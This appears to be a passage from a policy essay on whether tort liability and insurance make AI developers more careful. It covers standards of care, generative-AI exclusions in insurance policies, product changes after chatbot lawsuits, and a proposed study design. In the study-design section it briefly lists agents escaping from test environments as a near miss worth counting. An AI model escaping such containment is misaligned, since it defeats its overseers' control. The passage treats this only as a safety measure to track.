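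In an AI case, the standard of care a court chooses may affect developers' behavior more than the size of the damages. If judges measure developers against industry custom, as the business groups supporting Tesla want for carmakers, even enormous damages may change little. Judges could change much more by naming a precaution that a reasonable developer would take, as the court did with radios in *The T.J. Hooper*.

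The effect of liability is sometimes clear without statistics. In 1985 a federal jury in Kansas awarded $10 million in punitive damages against Playtex over the death of Betty O'Gilvie, who developed toxic shock syndrome after using its super-absorbent tampons. The judge cut the award to $1.35 million after Playtex said it was withdrawing some of its products and strengthening its warnings. An appeals court restored the full amount in 1987. Few cases link damages to a product change so directly, and this one reached court only after a death.

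### How insurers and AI companies have reacted

Outsiders can check how insurers have reacted to AI because exclusions are written into policies. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in the United States, and no replacement cover from insurers in the ordinary state-regulated market. Without the total number of policies, that count cannot show how common the exclusions are. Most insurers' policies do not mention AI, according to a think-tank report covered in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding express cover while American insurers concentrate on exclusions.

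Plans to exclude AI risks are weaker evidence than insurance policies already in force. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes insurers preparing to exclude AI risks, but some may never do so. In 2025 AIG and other insurers asked American regulators for permission to use such exclusions, but AIG said it had no immediate plans to apply them.

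Insurance exclusions for AI are also not evidence that anyone has become more careful. A hospital that knows its insurance excludes AI errors has more of its own money at stake, so it may supervise its system better. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, thinks most business customers have not checked their cover. A hospital that has not noticed the exclusion will behave as before, and it will have less money to pay damages if its patients sue.

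The exclusions create a new legal gap. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over which claims they apply to. If a doctor misses a tumour after reading notes that an AI system drafted, a court will have to decide whether the patient's claim arose out of AI. American judges traditionally read unclear policies against the insurer that wrote them, which would favour cover here.

AI companies have also changed their products after lawsuits. In September 2025, about five weeks after the Raine family sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. That November, a year after Megan Garcia sued, Character Technologies stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It is hard to show that the lawsuits caused these changes, because the Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, and senators had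 proposed banning them for minors. It is also unknown whether the changes have prevented any deaths.

Still, both companies acted while the cases were pending, whereas device makers tend to wait. Software costs less to change than a hip joint, and the press was covering the cases. If that pattern holds, the seven-year delay in the device study may overstate how much a lawsuit would slow an AI company.

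Companies' warnings to investors about AI lawsuits are much weaker evidence. Shareholders can sue a listed company that fails to disclose a known risk, so companies have good reason to mention the risk whether or not they have changed anything.

### Why these findings may not apply to catastrophes

All of this research concerns injuries that happen often enough to produce a steady supply of claims.

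| Setting | What changed the defendants' exposure | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Implant materials | Lawsuits, then a statute | 651 lawsuits against DuPont |
| Medical devices | Lawsuits and a Supreme Court ruling | 215,483 cases from 1995 to 2020 |
| Small aircraft | A statute | Up to 900 lawsuits a year |
| Malpractice | Statutes and some court rulings | Thousands a year |

Firms in these industries learned from experience what an injury costs, and insurers could set premiums from past claims. Nobody has brought a claim over an AI catastrophe, so developers have to estimate their liability without past cases, and managers who do not believe in the danger will underestimate it. The damages in these studies were also mostly within the defendants' means, while the theory suggests that liability deters less when the harm exceeds what the firm can pay. Mock trials like the one Nguyen and colleagues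 ran cannot help much here, because they show how jurors divide blame, not how firms respond.

The device study also shows how much lawsuits depend on what victims can find out. Between 1999 and 2019 the FDA let makers of about 100 kinds of device send some reports of injuries and malfunctions, 5.8 million in all, to a database that the public could not see. Lawsuits became more likely as public reports accumulated, but the hidden reports did not affect the likelihood of a lawsuit. California's law on AI incidents keeps developers' reports to the state confidential, so officials may learn a great deal from them without developers becoming more afraid of being sued.

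Judges' default rules are even harder to study, because most of the legal changes in these studies came from legislatures or waves of lawsuits. The closest test is *Riegel*, the catheter case. After the 2008 ruling, lawsuits over devices that had passed the FDA's full review fell relative to those over other high-risk devices. The link between lawsuits and fewer new products also disappeared for the fully reviewed devices. Galasso and Luo suggest that the remaining suits were more often about faulty manufacture than about design.

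But *Riegel* is a poor guide to what a default does, because the statute's wording probably decided the case, and AI models in the United States don't go through a comparable review.

### The missing study

A better study would start from rulings in which a default actually decided who paid. Federal appeals courts mostly assign judges to three-member panels at random, and economists have used this to study rulings on government seizures of property. A researcher could collect cases in which a panel had to fill a gap about a new technology, and ask lawyers who do not know what happened next to apply the three-part test. Some of these cases would have gone to judges who usually favour injured people and others to judges who usually favour business. Because the judges were assigned at random, later differences between firms in the two groups could be attributed to the rulings rather than to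 public alarm that also led to new statutes.

The study would have to measure precautions and near misses, because disasters would be too rare to show whether liability made a difference. Suppose ten developers work under each kind of ruling for ten years, and liability halves a developer's yearly chance of causing a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The researcher would expect one disaster without liability and half a disaster with it. The study could measure, for example, how many days a developer takes to fix a danger its tests have found, how often it delays a release, and how often agents escape from a test environment. Outside auditors would need to record these figures, because companies would choose flattering ones if they reported their own.

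Even then, a few large developers sell the same model everywhere. If a ruling in California makes one of them more careful, its customers in Texas get the safer model too, which leaves the researcher without an unaffected group for comparison. The method would work better for hospitals and other deployers, which are more numerous and more local. Settlements are another problem, because companies may settle the cases with the most damaging facts before they reach an appeals court.

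For developers, the most practical substitute is a careful record of the precautions they take before and after one important ruling. The California appeals court that will review the ChatGPT cases may provide such a ruling when it decides whether a chatbot is a product. Auditors would have to start the record before that decision, because companies may adjust as soon as they can guess the result.
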